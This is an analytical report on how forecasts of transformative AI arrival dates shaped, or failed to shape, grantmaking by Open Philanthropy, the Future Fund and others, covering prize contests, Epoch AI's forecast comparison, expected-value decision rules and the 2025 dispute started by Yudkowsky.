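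Unlike in 2016, Karnofsky also said how far he thought others could reasonably disagree. He could sympathise with someone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at 25% or 75%, but he would have struggled to understand anyone who put the chance by 2036 below 10% or above 50%.

In December 2025, in the discussion Yudkowsky had started, he wrote, "I'm now at >50% by 2036, indeed by 2031 or so". This was outside the range he had found understandable four years earlier. AI had advanced a great deal in that time, so the change doesn't prove that his earlier estimate was unreasonable. He accepted that the estimate might count as a bad forecast if the change had been foreseeable. He knew of very few people whose comparably specific forecasts looked more correct, though he acknowledged that Kokotajlo had been closer to the truth in an earlier exchange between them.

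Karnofsky also argued that good decisions don't always need good forecasts. A trader can decide whether to buy a share without working out the probability of every future price. Similarly, any probability from 10% to 50% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 was enough for Karnofsky to treat it as urgent. This is a reasonable argument for making AI a priority, but funders need a more precise forecast to choose between slow and fast projects.

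### Acting without a field of experts

Karnofsky thought the right experts were hard to identify because forecasting transformative AI draws on computer science, neuroscience, growth economics, history and probability. He opposed relying only on AI researchers, which he compared to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. He thought AI researchers knew part of the answer, but that forecasting a technology's effects takes different skills from building it. He also wasn't sure that universities were the natural place for this work, since it is more like predicting an election than studying how governments behave.

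He had some sympathy for sceptics who saw a small, insular group telling itself a story about its own place in history. They might reasonably ask to hear about it again once hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another's work and reached agreement. Karnofsky agreed that the discussion was too small and too uniform, but he gave three reasons not to wait:

- A mature field could take decades to develop, and each extra year of preparation is valuable.
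- If the idea became better known and more influential, it would attract the critics who could refute it.
- Someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to act on an important problem.

The first and last arguments are good reasons to act under uncertainty, though they don't support any particular probability. The argument about attracting critics is weaker, because an idea that gains influence also gains funding, and people whose salaries depend on the idea may be reluctant to look for its flaws. A funder can reduce this problem by paying for criticism directly.

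### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes for published analysis that changed its mind. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, supplied the starting probabilities. He described them as fair betting odds and not necessarily the views of the whole team.

| Proposition | Starting probability | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
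|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The fund offered $500,000 for work that moved one of its probabilities to a threshold, and $1.5 million for work that moved the 2043 figure or the loss-of-control figure below 3% or above 75%. It also promised smaller prizes for useful work that did not change its probabilities. The fund counted as AGI any AI that transformed the world as profoundly as programs that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

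Beckstead's figures already combined models with judgement. He cited Davidson's 8% probability of AGI by 2036 as a starting point, expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving for some decades, and broadly shared Cotra's view of how much computation AGI would need. Progress in deep learning persuaded him that AGI within five to ten years was possible, but not that it was likely.

He described the result as a probability spread over the rest of the century, about twice as dense at the start as at the end. This fits his numbers, because if the density falls in a straight line to half its starting level by 2100 and the total is 60%, the chance before 2043 is about 20%.

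The thresholds made arguments for later AGI more likely to win a prize than arguments for earlier AGI, even if Beckstead was unbiased. Suppose an argument was certain to move his 20% to either 10% or 45%. His current figure should equal the average of the two results weighted by their chances, so the chances must be five in seven for 10% and two in seven for 45%. Arguments for later AGI should then win two and a half times as often as arguments for earlier AGI.

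The Future Fund expected people to doubt that a funder that had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. It therefore planned to have superforecasters, chosen by Good Judgment, independently review some entries. If the superforecasters thought the fund had wrongly refused an entry one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000.

None of this was tested, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the Future Fund's team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

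### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) announced a successor to the Future Fund's contest, open to work written since the Future Fund's announcement. The rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023) listed six prizes totalling $225,000 for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or on the risk of catastrophe from losing control of it.

The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy's own staff. Their probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same figures as the Future Fund's thresholds. The Future Fund could therefore have paid $500,000 for an argument that moved Beckstead only as far as a view someone at Open Philanthropy already held.

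*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest received 135 entries. Changing a judge's beliefs counted for two thirds of the assessment, and clarifying the relevant concepts counted for one third. Five of the six winning entries were about risk. The sixth, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, won a top prize of $50,000, as did an essay on evolution.

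Their essay used financial markets to judge when AI would arrive. If people expect AI to make them much richer or kill them soon, they have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Rates had not risen in this way, so either investors were wrong or transformative AI was not close. Several readers objected that most investors had never seriously considered the question. Matthew Barnett added that expecting transformative AI might push rates down by making people invest more, for instance because they hoped to live longer. Ted Sanders, another entrant, replied that investors lose money when they are wrong, so their view is some evidence. Investors do have that incentive, but a market price is another way of pooling judgements, so it reveals little about a possibility that few traders have thought about.

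When a reader asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He gave no before-and-after probabilities. Neither contest therefore produced a documented change in a funder's forecast, though the judges may have changed their minds about individual arguments.

Yudkowsky later complained that the contest had predictably rewarded essays arguing for later dates and lower risk, when events were moving the other way. Schukraft said the judges wanted the best challenges to their views, so naturally the winners were more sceptical than the judges. But an essay arguing for much earlier dates would also have challenged most of the panel. Only one winner was about timing, which is too few to show a bias about dates, but the results show that the contest failed to prepare the funder for the direction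 in which Karnofsky's own forecast later moved.

### Epoch AI's comparison

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts, five based on explicit models and five on judgement. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts within each group. They weighted each model by how likely its assumptions and methods were to be essentially right, and each judgement by how likely its forecasters were to be well calibrated.

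| Forecast | Chance by 2050 | Median | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | | | |
| Biological anchors | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Timing of past economic revolutions | 8% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Rate of past discoveries in AI | 8% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Combined* | 27% | 2089 | |
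| **Judgement-based** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus users | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast, 2022 | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Combined* | 57% | 2045 | |

Epoch AI combined the models' forecasts using a weighted average of probabilities, because the models start from different assumptions. It combined the forecasters' judgements using the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster had already tried to take all the evidence into account.

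The choice of pooling rule explains little of the gap between the models and the judgements. Recalculated from the rounded table, the 2050 figure for the models is about 29% with the average and 24% with the geometric mean. The figure for the judgements is about 57% with either rule.

The choice of weights affects the model-based forecasts much more than the judgement-based ones. Using the average in every case, the models give about a 41% chance by 2050 with the weights of the staff member who most favoured biological anchors, and about 16% with the weights of the one who least favoured them. The judgement-based forecasts give 54% to 59% across the eight people's weights. A funder who replaces expert opinion with several models therefore still needs someone's opinion about which model to trust.

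The two groups also cover different events. Some forecasts concern AGI and others transformative AI, and one model estimates when someone could simulate a human brain, which is only one possible route to either. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing dates. It could not use Karnofsky's "more than 10%" by 2036 as an exact point, so it drew a curve from his other two figures. That curve reached 10% in 2024, a forecast he never made.

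### What each kind of evidence is good for

AI Impacts says trustworthy quantitative models, where they exist, are better than expert guesses. Even an imperfect model can help locate a disagreement. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament into the biological anchors model. The model then gave about a 20% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050, compared with about 46% using Cotra's inputs.

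The two sides differed on spending, for example. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, according to a participant in the Yudkowsky discussion, while Cotra had expected $1 billion by 2025. Anyone can compare these forecasts with what companies actually spend, years before learning whether either date for transformative AI was right.

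Forecasters using their judgement can consider evidence that no model includes. Epoch AI suggested that this might explain why its judgement-based forecasts gave earlier dates than the models, but it couldn't tell whether the forecasters distrusted the models or accepted them with different inputs. Karnofsky's later revision was earlier than even the judgement-based median of 2045. This is some evidence that the models omitted something important, though the revision is itself only a forecast.

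People also disagree about how much a weak model should change someone's forecast. In the Yudkowsky discussion, one defender of biological anchors called it a bad way to predict AI timelines but better than every alternative, and argued that someone with only vague opinions can reasonably change them a lot after seeing an imperfect argument. Another participant replied that poor arguments exist for every date, so finding one for 2050 is little evidence for 2050. If such an argument would appear 90% of the time when 2050 was about right and 80% of the time when it was not, seeing it should multiply the odds of 2050 by only 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125.

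The main question is whether the biological anchors model would have produced a noticeably different date if transformative AI had been much closer or further away. Its inputs for hardware prices and spending would have differed, which supports the model's defenders. But most of its uncertainty is about how much computation transformative AI requires, and Cotra had little she could measure to estimate that.

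### Counting the same evidence twice

If experts have read the models, their forecasts aren't separate evidence. A reader of the Epoch review pointed out that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation, and that Metaculus users and Samotsvety had taken biological anchors into account. Cotra's personal forecast was an update of the same model, and Karnofsky had said his dates were similar to the model's.

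Suppose a funder starts with a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and a model provides evidence that triples the odds, raising the probability to 25%. An expert who also started at 10%, and who has read the same model but has no other evidence, will also say 25%. If the funder triples the odds again because the expert's forecast rose, the funder counts the model's evidence twice and reaches 50%.

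Averaging causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose the model gives 30% and an expert's private evidence suggests 60%. The expert averages the two and reports 45%. A funder who then averages that with the model's 30% gets 37.5%. The model has three quarters of the weight in this result, though the funder may think the model and the expert count equally.

Epoch AI avoided some of this by not combining its two groups into a single forecast. The judgement-based forecasts still overlap with one another, so their close agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The reader who raised the problem responded by giving more weight to methods such as semi-informative priors, which use little information about AI itself. These methods are more independent, but not necessarily more accurate.

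Different funders also used the same reports. Beckstead cited Davidson and Cotra for the Future Fund's numbers and recommended Karnofsky's summary. Another foundation that averaged Beckstead's 20% by 2043 with the Open Philanthropy panel's estimates would have been combining forecasts based largely on the same research.

A funder can limit the damage by asking experts for a probability before showing them a model, then asking again afterwards.

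### Funders who pay for their own forecasts

Open Philanthropy wrote several of the models it used and paid for much of the expert evidence that might have checked them. It also funded Epoch, which reviewed that evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch for "worldview investigations" related to AI, following earlier support in June 2022. Among the models, Epoch's staff gave the highest average weights to two from Open Philanthropy. Both were unusually detailed, so they may well have deserved those weights, but readers of the review should know that Open Philanthropy funded Epoch.

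Outsiders can't always tell which forecasts a funder has paid for. In the Yudkowsky discussion, one participant thought Open Philanthropy had not funded a set of AI forecasts that its technical adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, had commissioned, and had found no such grant among those it had published. Steinhardt replied that Open Philanthropy had funded them, probably by paying the forecasting company directly.

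Yudkowsky suspected that forecasters could guess which answers a funder wanted. He suggested that Open Philanthropy liked to appear open to criticism but welcomed it only from people who expected AI later or thought it safer. Another participant replied that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than the funder's staff, which made it seem unlikely that they were trying to flatter them. The participant added that one could just as easily invent a motive for the opposite answer, since forecasters with more extreme views would make the funder look moderate. The forecasts can't confirm a theory about hidden motives if it can explain either result.

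The history of the 2022 tournament also counts against the idea that the Forecasting Research Institute simply told Open Philanthropy what it wanted to hear. Open Philanthropy provided no funding specifically for the tournament. Two months after it ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future work. In 2023, it gave the institute a further $75,000 prize, separate from the contest, because it considered the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. This defence doesn't extend to the institute's later studies, which depended on Open Philanthropy for much more money than the prize.

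AI Impacts accepts that people may reasonably ask who pays for research. Grace argues that money for its surveys has been easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on paying respondents in order to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please the donor. Grace admits that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also make such payments, and finally appeals to the team's own experience of making its decisions, which outsiders can't check.

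Readers can use a survey's published questions and data to look for bias in that survey, but not to find out which studies went unfunded. A foundation that already thinks transformative AI may arrive soon has more reason to pay for research on it, and researchers who share that view have more reason to apply. The resulting forecasts could lean towards early dates even if everyone answered honestly.

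## When does a different date lead to different grants?

A new forecast should change a funder's choice only if it changes which grant has the highest expected value. To find that value, the funder estimates how much good a grant would do for each possible arrival date, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that date, and adds up the results:

expected value = sum over all dates of (probability of that date) × (value of the grant if AI arrives then)

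The formula for Ord's book, V × (1 − p), is the special case in which a grant is worth nothing if AI arrives first.

An example with two possible dates, "soon" and "late", shows how the rule works. Grant A pays for tests of AI systems that companies are about to release. The grant is worth 10 if transformative AI comes soon and nothing if it comes late, because the tests will be out of date by then. Grant B starts a doctoral programme, which is worth 3 if transformative AI comes late and nothing if it comes soon. The funder can afford only one.

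| Chance that AI comes soon | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Better grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.85 | B |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | B |
| 26% | 2.6 | 2.2 | A |
| 80% | 8.0 | 0.6 | A |

Grant A is better when 10p > 3(1 − p), or when p is above 3/13 (about 23%). A funder should therefore switch from B to A if p rises from 20% to 26%, but stay with A if p rises from 30% to 80%, even though the second change is much larger.

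If A is worth a and B is worth b, the threshold probability for choosing A is b / (a + b). With B worth 3, raising A's value from 10 to 30 lowers the threshold from 23% to 9%. Karnofsky's "at least 10%" would then be enough to choose A. If "soon" meant by 2043, every estimate on Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest panel would also be enough, since the panel's estimates for AGI by that date ran from about 10% to about 45%. With A worth 10, some of those estimates would favor A and others B. A threefold error in the value of a grant is easy to make, and here it affects the choice more than most of the disagreement about dates does.

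The date matters less when one of the available grants does some good whether AI comes soon or late. Suppose grant C trains government officials and is worth 5 if AI comes soon and 2.5 if it comes late. C is the best of the three grants whenever the chance of "soon" is between 9% and 33%, so two advisers who put that chance at 12% and 30% would both choose it.

The rule also implies that better forecasts are worth more when p is near the threshold. With only A and B available and p at the 23% threshold, learning the true date before choosing would double a funder's expected value, from 2.3 to 4.6. At 80%, the same knowledge would raise it only from 8 to 8.6, because the funder would usually have chosen correctly anyway.

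Switching to faster projects has drawbacks too. *Enough about AI timelines* criticizes people for abandoning projects that might not peak until 2029, then spending months looking for faster ones that turn out to be worse. Suppose the slow project is worth 10 and has a 30% chance of coming too late, so its expected value is 7. A quicker replacement worth 6, with a 10% chance of coming too late, has an expected value of 5.4. Switching makes sense only if the slow project's chance of coming too late exceeds 46%, and the time spent searching raises that threshold.

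### Spending now or later

A funder must also decide how fast to spend its money. A dollar invested at 5% a year above inflation becomes $1.63 after ten years. If the saved dollar would be useless should AI arrive in that time, and a dollar spent today does the same good whenever AI arrives, then waiting is better when 1.63 × k × (1 − p) is more than 1. Here p is the chance that AI arrives within ten years, and k is the good a dollar will do then divided by the good it does now.

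| Good done by a dollar in ten years, compared with today | Waiting is better if the chance of AI within ten years is |
|---|---|
| Half as much | Never better |
| The same | Below 39% |
| Twice as much | Below 69% |

Ord's view that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later suggests that k is below 1. If k is as low as a half, the funder should spend now regardless of the forecast. A funder that expects to learn which kinds of work help might put k above 1.

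AI could also raise k. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all rely increasingly on AI systems to help with safety as those systems improve. If AI can do much of the research shortly before transformative AI arrives, a dollar might buy far more research then than today. But the funder would have to recognise that this period had begun and spend the money within perhaps a few months. Some of that spending would also depend on people and organisations that take years to develop.

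The table treats the decision as all or nothing, but a real funder can spread its spending over time. Suppose that in each period, four times as much money does only twice as much good. With k = 1, the best share of the budget to spend now is 1 / (1 + 1.63(1 − p)²), where p is the chance of AI within ten years. That share is 43% if p is 10%, 63% if p is 40%, and 87% if p is 70%. Every revision to the forecast therefore changes the best rate of spending a little, even though the choice between two grants may stay the same across a wide range of forecasts.

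Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modeled this problem more fully in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). In their model, money earns a return until funders spend it on research or on influence over how people develop AI. Whether AGI goes well depends partly on how much research and influence have built up by the time it arrives. Users enter their own timelines and other assumptions. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. The actual rate at the time was at most 3%.

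The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on inputs that nobody can measure, such as how quickly extra research stops being useful. But even the bottom of the range was above what funders were spending, so the advice to spend faster depended less on the forecast than the exact rate did. Many forecasters have since moved their dates earlier, which by itself favours spending faster.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and related work doubled between 2024 and 2025 and should roughly triple in 2026. This growth is consistent with the model, under which a funder should spend more if it comes to expect transformative AI sooner. But a funder would also spend more if it had more money or better applicants, so the totals don't show when Coefficient Giving expects transformative AI to arrive.

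### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's beliefs

Yudkowsky thinks that Open Philanthropy's forecasts damaged its grantmaking. He made this claim in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on two forums on 20 December 2025, and asked people with inside knowledge to refute it. He was not a neutral observer, because he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had sought money from Open Philanthropy.

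He claimed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more widely, had expected AI to arrive too late and underestimated its risk, and that these beliefs were "in control of funding". His two examples were Cotra's 2020 report, which put the median arrival date about 30 years away, and Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5% risk of catastrophe. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the funder's view, and that such beliefs would determine MIRI's chances of a grant.

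Yudkowsky also said he would change his mind if he saw evidence from before ChatGPT that people with earlier dates or higher risk estimates had held real power over substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. He would not count letting staff argue about dates internally or conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared that concession to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within a week, while others are trying to get everyone into the lifeboats.

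The most direct reply came from a participant who was apparently Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrives within 30 years and the risk is above 10%. Many staff thought these scenarios were easier to influence, and many thought them likely. He argued that the grants would have been very different if the funder had done whatever was best for a late and fairly safe arrival. As evidence, he cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that AI would have been a lower priority without a real chance of arrival within 20 years. He admitted that he had given no similar evidence about the level of risk.

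Another participant, who had once worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted part of the criticism. This person said a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right if one had to attribute beliefs to the whole organisation around 2020. But the participant doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because people almost always want to prepare for early arrival, when they can make more difference. The participant could not say whether the beliefs had affected grants for public communication, and recalled that few such projects were ready to fund in 2020.

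Karnofsky, who had overseen the AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, replied that good decisions don't always need good forecasts. As part of this argument, he wrote that he had spent significant time in those years asking what the funder should do if it had ten, five or three years left, and whether it was already doing those things.

Karnofsky went further and said that following the people with the earliest dates would often have led to worse grants. Many of them wanted more money for technical alignment research and less effort on policy. Another common view was that the funder should give away as much money as it could. He did not wish it had done so, even assuming AGI was a year away. His account is a fair warning that an early date doesn't determine what to fund. But he was judging his own decisions, and nobody can observe what the other grants would have achieved.

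The replies on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* were mostly about who had believed what. Yudkowsky had singled out effective altruists in Oxford. Ord replied with results from an exercise he ran in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in which he and seven others drew their AGI timelines without seeing one another's. Their individual median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the middle date was 17 years away. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time, and that people around the funder generally expected AI sooner than Cotra later forecast in her report.

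Ord's figures are strong evidence against the claim about Oxford, though they cover only eight people. They are weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy because, although it gave the institute several grants, a grantee's opinion doesn't determine how its funder spends money.

Two others questioned whether the forecasts had been bad. titotal pointed out that neither AGI nor the feared catastrophe had happened yet. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. He thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable for such extreme growth, and his own median was around 2045.

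### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky did not accept that preparing for early arrival cleared Open Philanthropy of blame. The funder could tell people to prepare in case AI arrived sooner, but he argued that whether this helped depended on what would have happened without the funder. He wrote that Open Philanthropy might imagine even fewer people would have taken MIRI seriously without it. He thought only ChatGPT had broken the deadlock, and that the funder's views did more harm than good afterwards.

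Shlegeris objected that the comparison left out the fact that this passenger was also one of the main people acting on the possibility that the ship would sink fast.

Yudkowsky also argued that funders tend to get papers that make things worse when they tell researchers that AI is probably many years away and probably won't kill everyone, but offer them money to write papers just in case. Asked why earnest researchers would produce harmful work, he blamed the selection of people who get funded and researchers' awareness of what their funder wants to hear. He didn't estimate how much each contributed or name a harmful paper, so readers can't test his argument against the grants.

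Owen Cotton-Barratt saw the reports as sincere attempts to reason in public. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed they were sincere, but that it is very hard to keep one's forecasts free from the influence of funders and friends, and Open Philanthropy hadn't treated this as a hard problem.

Much of the disagreement arises because Yudkowsky and his critics were discussing different numbers. Yudkowsky asked whose median had determined decisions, while his critics described people acting on the early part of their distributions. A grantmaker with a distant median can still favor a grant designed for early arrival. Suppose the median is 30 years away, but the grantmaker gives a 15% chance of AI within ten years and thinks that such a grant does ten times as much good if AI comes early as a slow grant does if AI comes late. The expected values are 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 for the early-arrival grant and 0.85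 × 1 = 0.85 for the slow one, so the grantmaker funds the first.

The critics' argument holds only if funders have that extra leverage, and they may not. With only two years left, there may be too little time to train anyone or pass a law, and Forethought's essay on the subject argues that early arrival doesn't obviously give funders more influence. If the grant for early arrival did only five times as much good, its expected value would be 0.75, and the grantmaker should fund the slow one.

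The median still matters under this argument. Someone with a 70% chance of AI within ten years would spend faster and drop more slow projects than someone with a 15% chance, and the two would say different things in public. A foundation can base its grants on the early part of a distribution while readers of its reports remember the median and plan their careers around it. Yudkowsky said he would probably not have objected to Cotra's report if Open Philanthropy had labelled it as obviously wrong but possibly worth building on.

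| Part of the charge | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's best-known forecast had a median about 30 years away | True of Cotra's 2020 report, though the funder said it had no institutional view |
| That median controlled its grants | Its 2016 and 2017 statements say that arrival within 20 years was a major reason for the work |
| It never promoted higher estimates of the risk | In August 2022, Karnofsky publicly rejected confident estimates below 10% or above 90% that AI would take over |
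| Its beliefs cost MIRI funding | Yudkowsky's memory of private conversations |
| Earlier dates would have led to better grants | No evidence either way |

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant offered the August 2022 statement as an answer to the second half of Yudkowsky's test. Yudkowsky thought it was another unhelpful thing to say in a dire situation. The statement came three months before ChatGPT's release and concerned the level of risk rather than dates.

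The strong version of the charge, that the funder acted as though AI were 30 years away, is therefore wrong. A weaker version, that earlier dates would have made the funder spend more or support different people, could still be true. Internal grant memos could help settle this if they recorded the probabilities staff used and the applications they turned down.

Karnofsky also reported that by December 2025 his dates had moved much earlier, but the upper end of his range for the chance of an AI takeover had fallen from 90% to perhaps 50%. The earlier dates raise the expected value of urgent safety grants, but the drop in his upper estimate probably lowers it, because there may be less danger for the grants to prevent.

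### What the grants themselves show

Open Philanthropy decided that AI risk was worth preparing for before it published any probability for when transformative AI would arrive. In its 2015 review, it argued that extreme uncertainty, plausible risks and very large stakes together favoured preparing. It supported the Future of Life Institute's research programme the same year. The 10% estimate it published in 2016 affected only how high a priority AI became.

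The write-up of an early grant to MIRI suggests that forecast dates had little effect on the amount. According to one participant in the Yudkowsky discussion, Open Philanthropy considered figures from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger grant would send. The participant had also heard a rumour that academics had warned Open Philanthropy against associating with MIRI. If this second-hand account is right, Open Philanthropy was worried about its reputation, and a forecast of AGI in ten years instead of 30 would not have removed that worry.

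AI governance means the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020, lists 37 grants made at least partly for AI governance since 2015, 17 of them in 2020. It explains the choices at length but gives no arrival date for transformative AI more precise than the "coming decades".

The main difficulty the funder describes is uncertainty about whether a goal would help or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might improve relations between states through economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare. The funder illustrates the effect of this uncertainty with two hypothetical $1 million grants.

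| | No effect | Gain of 100 units | Loss of 100 units | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant that can only fail or succeed | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40 units |
| Grant that can also do harm | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20 units |

Both grants have the same chance of success, but the possibility of harm halves the second one's expected value. A better forecast of the date would not remove that possibility. A funder that doesn't know whether a regulation is good or bad still won't know after learning that transformative AI will arrive in 2032, though it will know how soon it will find out.

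The funder responded by supporting research into which goals would help, scholarships, career advice and expert advice for governments. Scholarships can take a decade to affect policy, while a briefing can affect it within weeks. The funder's own example of fast work comes from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke apart. The task force briefed two American senators that November. By Senator Sam Nunn's account, the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks, and Congress went on to provide hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle the weapons.

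Open Philanthropy uses the case only to show that governance work can have a large effect, but the case also shows that policy work isn't always slow. The report could move quickly because the experts already existed and everyone could see the crisis. A funder that waits for an equally obvious sign from AI would need to have paid for the expertise beforehand.

Around the end of 2024, Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the funder was very unsure how large the risks from AI were, which were the most worrying, when the worst might occur and what could reduce them. It had therefore put most of its money in this area into developing talent and producing basic knowledge, instead of promoting particular solutions. This resembles choosing grant C, except that training people takes years and is worth much less if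 transformative AI arrives within two.

Muehlhauser also warned that most guesses he had heard about why the funder rejected applications were wrong. It often declined work it thought important because another organisation was better placed to fund it, or because staff had other priorities that quarter. Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, also had its own preferences. Anyone who tries to infer a funder's timeline from its rejections must first rule out these explanations.

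By 2026, Coefficient Giving had one team planning specifically for transformative AI to arrive within a few years, while other teams planned for a range of dates. This is a clearer sign that dates affect its grants than anything in the 2020 list. A large funder can divide its work this way because the best unfunded quick project and the best unfunded slow one may both be worth supporting, but a funder with money for only one project still has to choose between them.

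Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking in 2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in 2025, she said AI would probably outdo the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. She also described a panel of ten on which seven or eight people thought AGI, defined as AI that can do everything humans can, was more likely than not by 2030. Eight of the ten then said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. Cotra disagreed with the majority on both questions.

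Most of the panel therefore expected AGI earlier than Cotra did but thought it would change the world much less. When she questioned some of them, they switched to a weaker definition of AGI that existing systems nearly met. A funder that recorded only the dates would have thought the other panelists saw more need for urgent grants than she did. In the decision rule, their earlier dates raise the probability of "soon", but the smaller effects they expected lower the value of preparing for it.

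Expectations about speed can reverse what people want a grant to achieve. Cotra described enthusiasts who think AI will take 50 or 100 years to spread through the economy and would like to cut that to 35. Many people worried about extinction expect the upheaval to take anything from a week to five years and would like to stretch it to ten. The enthusiasts would fund work that removes regulations and the worried group would fund work that adds them, although the two groups differ much less in the speed they want than in the speed they expect.

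Other funders make grants without agreeing on a date. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks each of its recommenders to estimate how much good each additional dollar to each applicant would do, and a computer program uses those estimates to propose an allocation. A recommender who expects transformative AI soon can rate quick projects highly without first persuading the others. But a low rating could reflect either the recommender's expected date or their opinion of the applicant.

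The Future Fund came closer to saying which forecasts would matter, because outsiders could tell from its prize thresholds roughly how big a revision it considered important. It collapsed before anyone could see whether crossing those thresholds would have changed its grants.
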